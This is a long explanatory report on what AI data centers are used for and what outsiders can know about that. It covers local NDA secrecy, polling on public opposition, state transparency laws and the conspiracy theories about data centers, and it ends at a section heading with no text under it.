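# Does disclosing what AI infrastructure is used for build public trust or suspicion?

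## What is AI infrastructure used for, and what can outsiders know about it?

AI infrastructure consists of data centers, the chips inside them, and the power supplies and networks that keep the chips running. Many of the largest new sites are in rural areas with open land and access to high-voltage lines. A large share of the capacity goes to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. These companies, and the firms that build and run data centers for them, usually tell the public little about who will use a site or for what purpose. It is an open question whether telling people more would help. Disclosure here means giving the public or officials information they could not otherwise easily get. It may reassure people, but it may also give them something new to object to.

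### What runs inside a data center

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Ordinary data centers store files and run websites. An AI data center holds mostly specialized processors, typically Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. These chips use so much electricity that people in the industry often measure a company's computing in watts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies how much computing the AI industry owns and uses, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

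A workload is a computing job. Training produces a model by adjusting the numbers inside it, over weeks or months, until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, such as a question to a chatbot. Much computing doesn't fit neatly into either category. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list other uses of a developer's research budget: experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs behind released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably made up a somewhat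 higher share of the actual calculation than of the spending.

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between research (including training) and inference. Epoch AI has assembled figures for three developers, shown here alongside its rough estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
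| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million (79%) | $38 million (21%) |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million (95%) | $9 million (5%) |

The figures in the two Chinese rows are the most reliable, as they come from documents the companies published when they listed their shares. The figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, come from press reports. Its inference figure, $2.7 billion spent on serving customers, is deduced from a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

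Figures for 2025 are also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed for its share offering that autumn. It does not show how the spending is split between uses because, as the investor research firm Sacra points out in *Anthropic*, the total includes spending beyond serving customers' requests.

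Developers also use their own models internally. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological datasets, and cites a press report that Anthropic's own chip-design team uses Claude for engineering work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. In such work the chips perform inference but the purpose is research, so someone observing the machines could not tell whether they were answering a customer or helping to develop the next model.

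Much AI computing is not used for frontier developers' models. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. The rest includes computing for the systems that choose advertisements for Google and Meta, and capacity that cloud companies rent out. Governments are among the customers. Epoch AI counts enterprise and government services as one of the main ways China's leading AI firms earn money, but its estimates of who uses the world's chips do not separate out a government share.

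### Facility, workload and end use

A question about what a data center is used for may concern the facility, the workload or the end use. The facility includes who owns the buildings, which company rents space or machines there (the tenant), and how much power and water the site uses. The workload is the kind of computing done there. The end use is what customers do with the computing or the model, such as medical research, advertising or policing. A truthful answer about one of these can leave out the others. For example, "This site will run AI inference for a cloud company" describes the workload and gives some indication of the tenant, but a resident worried about policing would not learn whether police will use the computing.

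Knowledge of the three levels is spread unevenly among the parties. The table describes the ordinary case, from which particular contracts will depart.

| Party | Facility | Workload | End use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (often itself the tenant) | The capacity it rents; site details if the landlord shares them | Everything it runs on machines it controls | What customers tell it and what their requests suggest |
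| Operator, the company that runs the building | Power, water, layout, tenants | How much computing runs, and when | Little |
| Other tenants, such as a cloud company | Their own lease and hardware | Their own jobs; the volume their customers run | What their contracts state |
| Utility | Consumption over time | A guess from the pattern of consumption | Nothing |
| Local council | Whatever the application contains, sometimes under a nondisclosure agreement | What the applicant volunteers | What the applicant volunteers |
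| Resident | What the council publishes and what neighbors see and hear | Press reports | Press reports and rumor |

The people who live closest to a data center know the least about what its computing is for, and the companies that could tell them may have no dealings with the town. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan in the prospectus, named Anthropic Direct, under which partner companies will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them. Such a partner could tell a council exactly how much electricity a building will use and still be unable to say what Anthropic plans to run there.

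Operators have some information about how their infrastructure is used. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. But Anthropic's own software decides which workload runs on which chips at which supplier. A utility has even less information. It might try to infer the workload from daily changes in electricity demand, assuming that people ask chatbots more questions during working hours. But Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and a developer that trains models during the quiet hours will tend to draw a steady amount of power throughout the day.

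End use is the hardest level to know, even for the developer. Some customers reach a model through a cloud company's service, and the developer may lack operational control over those machines, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026); such services made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Anthropic estimated that customers violating its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. A developer's published breakdown of what its customers do would therefore be an estimate, and could be wrong even if the developer was honest.

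Outsiders have become fairly good at estimating computing capacity at the facility level, but they rely on proxies because developers rarely disclose the exact chips they have, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity from the company's published electrical power figures, assuming that it bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold in the same period. This gives the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from reported spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

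Estimates for Anthropic are less certain. Epoch AI relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors. That would put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although its reported spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Outsiders also have to infer who uses a given building. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the sole or main user of a large Amazon campus in Indiana, because it was widely reported that Amazon built it for that purpose, and thinks the same is likely but less certain of a site in Mississippi. Company filings show some deals more clearly than others. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that SpaceX's prospectus records a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centers, while the larger Google and Amazon deals appear only within those companies' totals.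 None of these methods shows what the capacity is used for.

### Colossus, a site that changed its customers

The Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how quickly an accurate account of what AI infrastructure is used for can become outdated. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began building it in 2024 as a supercomputer for its own models. By 2025 residents were rallying against xAI's plan to run gas turbines for a new data center. SpaceX later acquired xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI, and in May 2026 Anthropic, which Musk had once accused of hating Western civilization, contracted for computing from Colossus. Anthropic said the capacity would help it serve subscribers to its paid Claude Pro and Claude Max plans, who had been complaining about usage limits (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*).

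The contract changed very little about the facility itself. The site reportedly houses more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which need power and cooling whichever company's software they run, so a neighbor who objected to the turbines had no reason to feel differently. But the workload did change. Chips that Musk had assembled for one company's models would now be used to answer questions from a competitor's customers around the world, for whatever purposes those customers had. If xAI had told Memphis in 2024 exactly what it planned to run, the statement could have been honest and still wrong two years later.

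The new arrangement is not permanent either. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of the amended prospectus, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, but either side can end two of the agreements on 90 days' notice. Notice on the earlier agreement is possible from January 2027, so Anthropic could be out by early April. A change of use occurs when a site serves a purpose other than the one its builders announced at approval. Whether this kind of switch counts as one depends on how specific the announcement was. Colossus is still "an AI supercomputer", but it is no longer "a supercomputer for xAI".

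### Trust, acceptance and conspiracy belief

People who argue about disclosure often conflate three attitudes that can change independently. Trust is the willingness to rely on what an institution says and does. Acceptance is the willingness to have a particular facility nearby. Conspiracy belief is the belief, whether true or not, that powerful people are secretly acting together for a harmful purpose.

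Suppose many people in a town believe a windowless data center on its edge tracks their phones. After months of silence, the operator publishes a list of tenants: a hospital group, an insurer, and a police agency that searches recorded video. Among people who believe the list, fewer now believe the rumor, and some trust the operator more because it volunteered an awkward fact. Acceptance of the data center may still fall, because residents who would have tolerated the hospital's records do not want the police video next door. People who distrusted the operator from the start may see the police contract as a sign of something larger, which would strengthen their conspiracy belief. A poll that measured only support for the data center would make the disclosure look like a failure and miss the gain in trust.

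### What Americans think of data centers nearby

Pollsters have measured acceptance more than any other attitude, and it is low. In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center in their area, including 48% who opposed it strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. When Gallup asked opponents of data centers in April to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers consume, with water and energy at 18% each. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself. A company that described its workloads and end uses in detail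 would directly address only the worries about AI, while opponents with other concerns would want to hear about the facility.

Opposition to new local data centers has also grown quickly, from 49% of adults in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, while support fell from 21% to 14%, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). But the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 39%, statistically unchanged from the spring. Heavy users of AI are much more hopeful about the technology than people who never use it, yet they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60%, compared with 64% of people who never use AI). This is fairly direct evidence that acceptance of data centers does not simply follow opinion of AI, and it suggests that persuading people of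 AI's benefits would not by itself win their support for a local site.

Annenberg's 61% does not show that opposition was lower in the summer than when Gallup found 71%, because Annenberg let respondents say that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and a quarter did, while Gallup offered no middle answer. Trends within a single series are safer to read, and the longest series points the same way. Among registered voters, opposition to local construction rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), while support for building data centers anywhere in the country fell from 65% to about 36%. Awareness grew during the first part of that period, as large projects became visible and public hearings drew attention. This is a reason not to assume that people oppose data centers because they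 have not heard enough about them, although news coverage of a fight over a site differs greatly from a company's own disclosure.

Many people still have only a vague idea of what data centers are. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a January 2026 POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults in which about a quarter either did not know what a data center was or got its main function wrong. Fifteen percent chose answers such as a place where the public can play virtual reality games, or a factory for phones and computers. Only 21% felt very confident in their answers about data centers. Asked about a new data center within three miles of home, 37% were in favor, 28% were against and 36% were neither, a much milder response than in later surveys. Disclosing that a data center devotes half its chips to inference would explain nothing to someone who thinks it makes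 phones. A useful disclosure would first have to explain what a data center does.

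## What did secrecy about data center projects do to local trust?

In many American towns, officials negotiated over a data center for months before residents knew about the proposal. The officials had often signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which barred them from sharing information with the people who elected them. When residents found out, they directed much of their anger at their own council. It is harder to establish whether the secrecy caused their distrust or brought out distrust they already felt.

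### How a project stays hidden

Officials may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) before learning what a project is. In *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, Huangpu describes how Talen Energy approached Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, about rezoning. High and his colleagues were open to hearing more, but Talen would meet only if they signed an NDA. High refused, and months later he learned that the company was planning a data center. The agreements that other Pennsylvania officials signed are mostly vague about what they cover. One between a member of the governor's cabinet and Amazon covers anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential".

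Louisiana's economic development agency gives each project a code name, such as "Project Gondor", and officials who sign nondisclosure agreements may not reveal even the company's name, according to Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026). Shreveport resident Abigail Whittington heard in November 2025 that a data center might be coming. She asked her mayor and several state legislators about it, but none gave her an answer because they had all signed agreements. She found out in February 2026, when the governor announced a $12 billion Amazon project.

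Some companies also negotiate through shell companies, which hide the real buyer. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (January 2026) describes how this worked in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people. In December 2023 the city's development corporation signed an NDA with an unknown firm named Balloonist LLC that barred the corporation from disclosing even "the existence of the project". In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 to approve an agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. That November the council created a special tax district to help pay for the development. The agendas and minutes of the two meetings do not mention a data center, so residents could not have learned about it from those records.

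The development corporation first spoke publicly of a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after it signed. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not confirm that it was behind the project until December 2025. It announced on its own platform that it was proud to call Beaver Dam home, and a resident wrote the first reply: "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

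### The developers' reasons

Companies have practical reasons to keep a project quiet at first. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Huangpu that land prices can change once people know a certain company is looking at a site. An owner who learns that one of the world's richest companies needs the last parcel can ask for a very high price. Tricia Braun, who runs the industry's coalition in Wisconsin, told Wisconsin Watch that a company making strategic investments does not want rivals to know where it is going or how fast.

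Confidentiality also matters to both sides in the bargaining. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's development agency, told Type Investigations that a company scouting several states does not want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering, or the other way round. She argued that NDAs make the state "more forthcoming" because the agency can bring in legislators and mayors early, instead of keeping most officials out of the talks for fear that a leak could lose the state the deal.

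Rules on inside information are another reason for NDAs. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data center company Applied Digital, called them his firm's main reason in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Applied Digital is publicly traded, and news of a possible campus could move its share price. A council member who bought shares after hearing about it, or tipped off a friend, could break the law without knowing it. An NDA warns such people and binds them to confidentiality. Finally, many early proposals come to nothing. The head of Beaver Dam's development corporation said that for months after signing, nobody knew whether the data center would be built.

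Most of these reasons justify secrecy only temporarily. The price of land stops mattering once the company has bought it. Larry Padora, a county commissioner in Pennsylvania who signed an NDA, told Huangpu that everybody knew the buyer was Amazon once the deed was recorded. Inside information becomes public when the company announces the project. But Beaver Dam's silence continued through two council votes. Janesville, Wisconsin, signed its NDA two months after telling the public that data center developers had approached it, so the agreement could not have hidden the idea of a data center there. Diorio, who opposes a blanket ban, accepted that governments might limit how long the agreements last or which topics they cover.

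Secrecy may also protect the company's bargaining position at the expense of the town's. Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, told Type Investigations that an official who cannot find out what other places have offered is in a worse position to negotiate. Garofalo traces the practice to Amazon's search for a second headquarters in 2018, when the company made every competing city and state sign an NDA and the offers reached billions of dollars.

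The agreements often hide who will use a data center. The only confidential fact Padora learned at his meeting was which company would use the site. In Limerick Township, also in Pennsylvania, a lawyer for a proposed data center said he was "not at liberty to disclose" who would use it, and that several companies were interested. Developers call such a company the "end user", but its name alone would not reveal what the data center is used for, which depends on that company's customers. Residents in these disputes mostly tried to find out which company was coming and what it had been promised, and rarely asked about workloads.

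### How common the agreements are

Nobody has counted data center nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) nationally. The best local count comes from Virginia, where sociologist Eric Bonds and student Viktor Newby sent public records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center. They found that 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Several news reports have misreported this as 25 of 31 projects, but one locality may host many projects and have NDAs for only some of them.

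In Wisconsin, local governments had signed nondisclosure agreements for four of the seven large projects pending in January 2026. Huangpu's requests in Pennsylvania turned up at least eight agreements, signed by township, county and state officials, among others. Louisiana records show that elected officials there have signed at least 54 since early 2024, though these cover many kinds of project, including a steel mill and a golf tournament. Type Investigations' *Gag order* (2026) reports that the governor, Jeff Landry, personally signed one with Meta's data center subsidiary. The Pennsylvania and Louisiana counts are minimums because they include only the agreements that the requests uncovered.

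Officials can also keep a project quiet without an NDA. The village staff of DeForest, Wisconsin, signed no NDA, yet they worked with the developer QTS for at least seven months before announcing a $12 billion proposal. Port Washington had no NDA for its $15 billion data center, which OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage are building. Police arrested three people at a council meeting there in December 2025, and residents tried to recall the mayor, whom they accused of secrecy. Comparing towns with and without NDAs would therefore count some secretive towns as open.

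### Rapides Parish and West Feliciana Parish

Applied Digital is building a $3.6 billion data center on 300 acres in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish. The first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the state-created board that negotiated the deal signed nondisclosure agreements, some of which date from December 2024. The agreements used the names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel".

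Louisiana residents found out about a data center deal when it was nearly done, according to *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026). They began to hear rumors toward the end of 2025. Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy, told NPR that when people asked, officials either did not respond or said the details were confidential. The board approved the deal on April 23, 2026, at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May.

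At a town hall in June, the board and the company told residents that a third party had studied the environmental effects and found them negligible, but that they would not release the study. The crowd booed, and some people yelled that the officials had signed an NDA. This partial disclosure went badly because residents could not check the claim, and the refusal reminded them of everything else they had not been told.

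McManus's view separates trust from acceptance. He told NPR that he understood "we have to have these things" and hoped the jobs would come, but he objected to "not being transparent with the people". Ralph Hennessy, the board's director, blamed the scene on "a vocal minority" and pointed out that NDAs are legal. Cummins was more sympathetic, saying he would love to stop using NDAs "because it just feels sneaky to people".

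In nearby West Feliciana Parish, parish president Kenny Havard chose not to sign NDAs for a $10 billion data center. The parish put the project's documents on its website, including the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal with the company. Residents still worry about water, power, noise and the tax incentives, but they know what the incentives are and can argue over whether they are too generous. If the two parishes are typical, openness changes what people argue about but does not end the dispute. These are only two cases, though, and the reporting on West Feliciana includes no measure of how much residents trust the parish government.

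### The retreat from secrecy

On March 18, 2026 (McIntyre 2026, *Secret's Out*), Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments and terminate those in force. It was the first major technology company to do so, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Microsoft's statement, *Putting communities first*, gives "strengthening public trust" as a reason. The company will still try to keep trade secrets and detailed designs, including security controls, out of public records. GeekWire reported that it will also keep using NDAs with private land sellers, so the land-price reason for secrecy still applies. The statement covers site plans but does not mention what Microsoft or its customers will run there.

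Critics gave Microsoft's announcement a qualified welcome. Wisconsin Watch's *Local data center critics praise Microsoft's pledge to stop using NDAs* (2026) quotes Blaine Halverson, who led opposition to a data center in Menomonie and thinks a company can give up NDAs and still be secretive. Microsoft had signed no NDA in Caledonia, Wisconsin, yet residents complained of secrecy, and the company withdrew its proposal. GeekWire also notes that Microsoft helped defeat a Washington State bill that would have required more transparency from data centers. A water policy advocate pointed out in WisBusiness' *Water policy advocate calls for more transparency around data center projects* that nothing obliges the company to keep to its new policy.

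Legislators in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against data center NDAs, but by August 21, 2026, only Delaware's had passed a legislature, according to Miller's *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (2026). Delaware's *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep information about data centers of 100 megawatts or more from the public. It passed the Senate 20–0 and the House 37–3 (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026).

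Florida's 2026 data center law does not ban nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) about data center projects. An earlier version of the bill would have voided them and fined violators up to $1,000, according to Florida Association of Counties' *Data Center Transparency and Utility Cost Protections* (2026), but the House rewrote it. Under the final law, a company can still ask a development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months but can no longer extend that for another 12, as Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484* explains. The sponsor told the Miami Herald that he would return to the subject of NDAs in the next session.

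By late October, the New Jersey Senate had passed a ban on NDAs in data center approvals, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Pennsylvania's House voted 171–31 to reserve a tax exemption for data centers that pledge not to use NDAs, and in August Governor Josh Shapiro barred the agencies he oversees from using them. His order does not cover townships, which decide much of the zoning. Wisconsin's bill stalled. In North Dakota, the governor called a similar bill unnecessary, and an industry representative objected that it could "halt or unwind a project" over a paperwork violation, according to News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*.

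Pima County, Arizona, has a compromise that addresses companies' reasons for secrecy more directly than a ban does. According to AI Now Institute's *NDAs*, the county's NDAs expire 90 days before any public body votes on a project, and all the details then become public. Companies can still buy land quietly, but residents have three months to read the terms. Under such a rule, Beaver Dam's residents would have known about the data center before the council created the tax district.

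### What happened across 3,222 counties

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on local resistance. Miklian, a researcher at the University of Oslo, assembled 2,191 data center projects from public sources and matched them to 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties had adopted by October 2026. Most are moratoria, which pause new applications, and 534 of the 603 date from 2026. The list is not fully verified, since its compilers flagged 234 entries for further checking.

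Miklian did not measure NDAs or trust. His closest measure is local news coverage, one way residents learn about a project that officials have not announced. For 191 counties whose first project appeared between January 2025 and August 2026, he searched for local or regional reports that identified the project in the month it was announced or the six months before. Residents had already taken some recorded action by the announcement in 22 of the 95 counties with such coverage, compared with 9 of the 96 without it. Among counties that had not yet adopted a restriction, 11 of the 82 with coverage adopted one over the next five months, as did 10 of the 82 without.

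Early news coverage was therefore associated with earlier protest, but not with more restrictions. Protests could also have prompted the coverage, since reporters write about projects that residents are protesting. The groups of 82 are too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in restrictions. Miklian concludes that access to local media helps communities resist successfully, but his comparison of restrictions gives that little support. It does suggest that developers cannot count on avoiding a moratorium by avoiding early publicity.

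Several of Miklian's other estimates are also uncertain. The table gives them in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Where the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no difference.

| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval | Includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rate of first restrictions after a project is announced | +0.89 | 0.53 to 1.25 | No |
| The same rate after a neighboring county with a shared opposition group restricts | +5.76 | −1.22 to 12.73 | Yes |
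| The same rate after a non-neighboring county with a shared group restricts | +1.41 | −0.15 to 2.97 | Yes |
| The same rate after a non-neighboring county with a shared news website restricts | +0.88 | −0.90 to 2.67 | Yes |
| Share of projects under construction where the county restricted within six months | −7.89 | −16.75 to 1.99 | Yes |

The firmest result is that a data center announcement makes a county more likely to adopt its first restriction. The effect is strongest in the first six months, when the monthly adoption rate rises by 1.76 percentage points, compared with a typical rate of only about one county in a thousand. The evidence that restrictions spread through shared groups or shared news, or that they stop construction, is suggestive at best.

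Residents who learn about a project late may fail to stop it, partly because many restrictions exempt projects already under way. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centers in March 2026 but let two projects in permitting continue under the old rules. Independence, Missouri, exempted the project it was already reviewing. These exemptions give a company a practical reason to stay quiet until it has filed for permits, whatever its reasons at the start. They also give residents practical grounds to complain that they heard too late.

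On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 jurisdictions across eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centers, and the side favoring development lost every one. Support for the restrictive position ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%. Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to presidential results, 29 had voted Republican in 2024. The votes measure acceptance, probably in places where a dispute had already begun. They don't show whether voters would have been more supportive of a project that its backers had announced from the start.

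### Did the distrust come first?

An NDA may matter only to residents who have already stopped trusting the council and company that signed it. They would assume the worst, while other residents would assume that the two are working out ordinary commercial details. If so, removing the NDA would remove a grievance but not restore trust.

There is some support for this view. NDAs have long been used in economic development, and Diorio points out that restaurants and big retailers sign them too, usually without drawing crowds to town halls. Bonds offers a different explanation in FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. He thinks secrecy is a greater concern when a project could use as much energy as a whole town, so people may object to it even if they weren't distrustful beforehand. The national polls described earlier fit the first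 view better, since most of the reasons opponents gave would apply under any disclosure policy.

Miklian counted 445 counties that restricted data centers, and 256 of them had no recorded project. If no company had proposed one there, a local NDA cannot have provoked the restriction. In 43 counties, local outlets were reporting on data center disputes before the first project there was announced, typically ten months earlier, although some of those reports concerned disputes elsewhere.

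The 256 counties are weaker evidence than they look. Miklian's inventory draws on public sources, so it would miss a project kept secret by an effective NDA. Throughout 2024, such a list would have shown no project in Beaver Dam. Some of those counties may also have been reacting to secrecy elsewhere, and a moratorium need not express distrust, since a council may just want time to write zoning rules. Recorded projects also matter, since 27% of counties with one adopted a restriction, compared with 10% of counties without.

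Some people's attitudes changed when they encountered the secrecy, which suggests that distrust does not always come first. High was willing to hear Talen's plans until it asked him to sign an NDA, a request that "left a major bad taste" in his mouth. McManus was ready to accept a data center but lost confidence in the officials who approved it. Both men criticized the concealment itself, and McManus criticized local politicians more than the AI industry. But reporters looking for a story about NDAs are likely to find people who dislike them, and interviews done afterward cannot show how much those people trusted their officials before.

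Secrecy probably lowers trust in the officials who kept the secret, though no one has measured by how much. It probably adds little to opposition to the data centers themselves, which is high even where nobody has hidden anything.

To learn whether secrecy itself damages trust or an NDA matters only where trust has already gone, researchers would need to measure trust before the news breaks. They could compare towns facing data centers of similar size, some with NDAs and some where officials published the terms early, and ask the same residents before and after the announcement how much they relied on their council and on the company. If secrecy itself does damage, trust should fall further in the NDA towns, including among residents who started out trusting. Under the second view, an NDA should have little effect on those residents.

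Towns that agree to NDAs may differ from those that refuse, for instance because they need the tax revenue more. A change imposed from outside the town would make a cleaner test. Researchers could study Delaware's ban, or compare Microsoft's sites before and after March 2026 with those of companies that kept their NDAs. The first survey would be difficult because asking a town about a secret project would reveal it. Researchers would have to ask many towns at once about their councils and about technology companies in general, then wait to see where the projects appeared.

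## What do people suspect data centers are for, and how much of it is true?

In the disputes over secrecy, most residents wanted to know which company was coming and what officials had promised it. During 2026, a suspicion also spread that companies and the government were hiding what the buildings were for. Some of the theories about their purpose are absurd, but others turned out to be partly right, and those are harder for a company to answer.

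### The theories in circulation

Goldman has reported from five communities facing large AI data centers and follows Facebook groups opposing such projects. In May 2026 she described posts calling data centers "surveillance centers", "military bases", "killing machines" and tools for "population control". Some people accused officials of putting data centers on farmland so that residents could no longer grow food. One poster claimed that Nvidia was secretly installing "mini AI data centers" outside new homes in order to "implant" people. In some groups, Goldman wrote, such posts had begun to drown out the grievances communities were trying to publicize.

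*Are AI and its Massive Data Centers the Answer* (DeWeese, 2026), an opinion piece in a conservative magazine, argues that companies are building the centers to gather data on every American. Natural News' *The Death Centers* (2026) promotes a book whose author thinks they exist to "gestate" a superintelligence that will replace humanity. Some critics of data centers have a motive for posting about them. Natural News is a conspiracy site that needs stories for its audience, and 404 Media has reported on "grifters" who use AI to churn out posts against data centers.

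The secrecy around real projects leaves room for such stories. Dan Caruso, an Indiana resident, told The New Republic that he first heard of a local project as "Razor 5" and imagined a factory making something like Motorola phones. The name changed again before he learned it was a data center for Amazon and Anthropic. Another Indiana resident, Rachel Wurfel, heard that Meta was building a "technology campus" and expected offices with software jobs. The finished site reminds her of "a military compound from a sci-fi movie". Neither claims that the army is inside, but both had learned that the first description of a project could be badly misleading, and neighbors can't see into a windowless building to check their guesses.

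### How many people believe them

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about data centers, but apparently not whether they believe these theories. The closest evidence is the reasons opponents gave Gallup, which mostly concerned resources, pollution and local quality of life. If fear of surveillance or population control were driving the opposition, it should have ranked higher, though some people may not want to tell a pollster they believe such things.

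General unease about surveillance is common. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) found that 44% of adults think technology companies should rarely or never hand over consumers' data when Immigration and Customs Enforcement asks for it, and 31% think the same about the FBI. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. People with these views don't necessarily believe any theory about data centers, but they would probably find the surveillance theory easier to accept.

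Polls on other conspiracy theories give a rough idea of what a data center poll might find. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Can the Government Control Hurricanes?*, a 2025 survey of over 1,000 people, found agreement ranging from 9% to 38% across its conspiracy statements. Change Research (2025) found that 29% of voters agreed that the government seeds clouds with chemicals, 23% that the Earth is flat, and 10% that mass shootings are staged. The flat-Earth figure is hard to believe and suggests that some respondents agree with almost anything, so a data center poll would probably overstate belief too.

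Even if the data center theories are new, conspiracy thinking may not be on the rise. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) found no systematic increase in the United States up to 2021. Its data end before the AI building boom, but they make it plausible that people who already distrusted powerful institutions have turned their suspicion to data centers.

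### Which claims are false, uncheckable or partly true

The theories differ a great deal in how well they survive a look at the facts.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia hides small data centers outside homes to implant people | False | Computers in a cabinet have no means of implanting anything |
| Officials choose farmland so that residents cannot grow food | False about the motive | Developers want open land near high-voltage lines, though the loss of farmland is real |
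| Companies build data centers in order to wipe out or replace people | False about the plan | Some developers do aim to build AI smarter than people, and some researchers fear disaster, but nobody has shown an intention to kill |
| A particular data center runs surveillance for the police or a spy agency | Usually impossible to check | Only the tenant and its customers know the end use, and sometimes only the customers |
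| Data centers do surveillance work | True of some | Governments run their own and also rent capacity from cloud companies |
| Data centers are military bases | False of most, with a factual core | Some military and weapons work does run in them |

The surveillance theory is the most awkward of these for the industry. The US National Security Agency has a large data center in Utah, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after press reports about mass surveillance of Palestinians. DeWeese mistakes a use of some data centers for the reason all of them are built. A company that replied "data centers are not for surveillance" would also be overgeneralizing. Even an honest operator often wouldn't know whether its customers were using its data centers for surveillance.

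The military theory also mixes fact and inference. Natural News' *Nine US Army bases will install private AI data centers* (2026) reports on an Army request for proposals to lease underused base land to commercial developers, and presents it as the "surveillance state" capturing the bases. If the site describes the request correctly, military land would host private data centers, but the lease alone would not show whether the Army or an online retailer was using the chips.

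### Ypsilanti Township and nuclear weapons research

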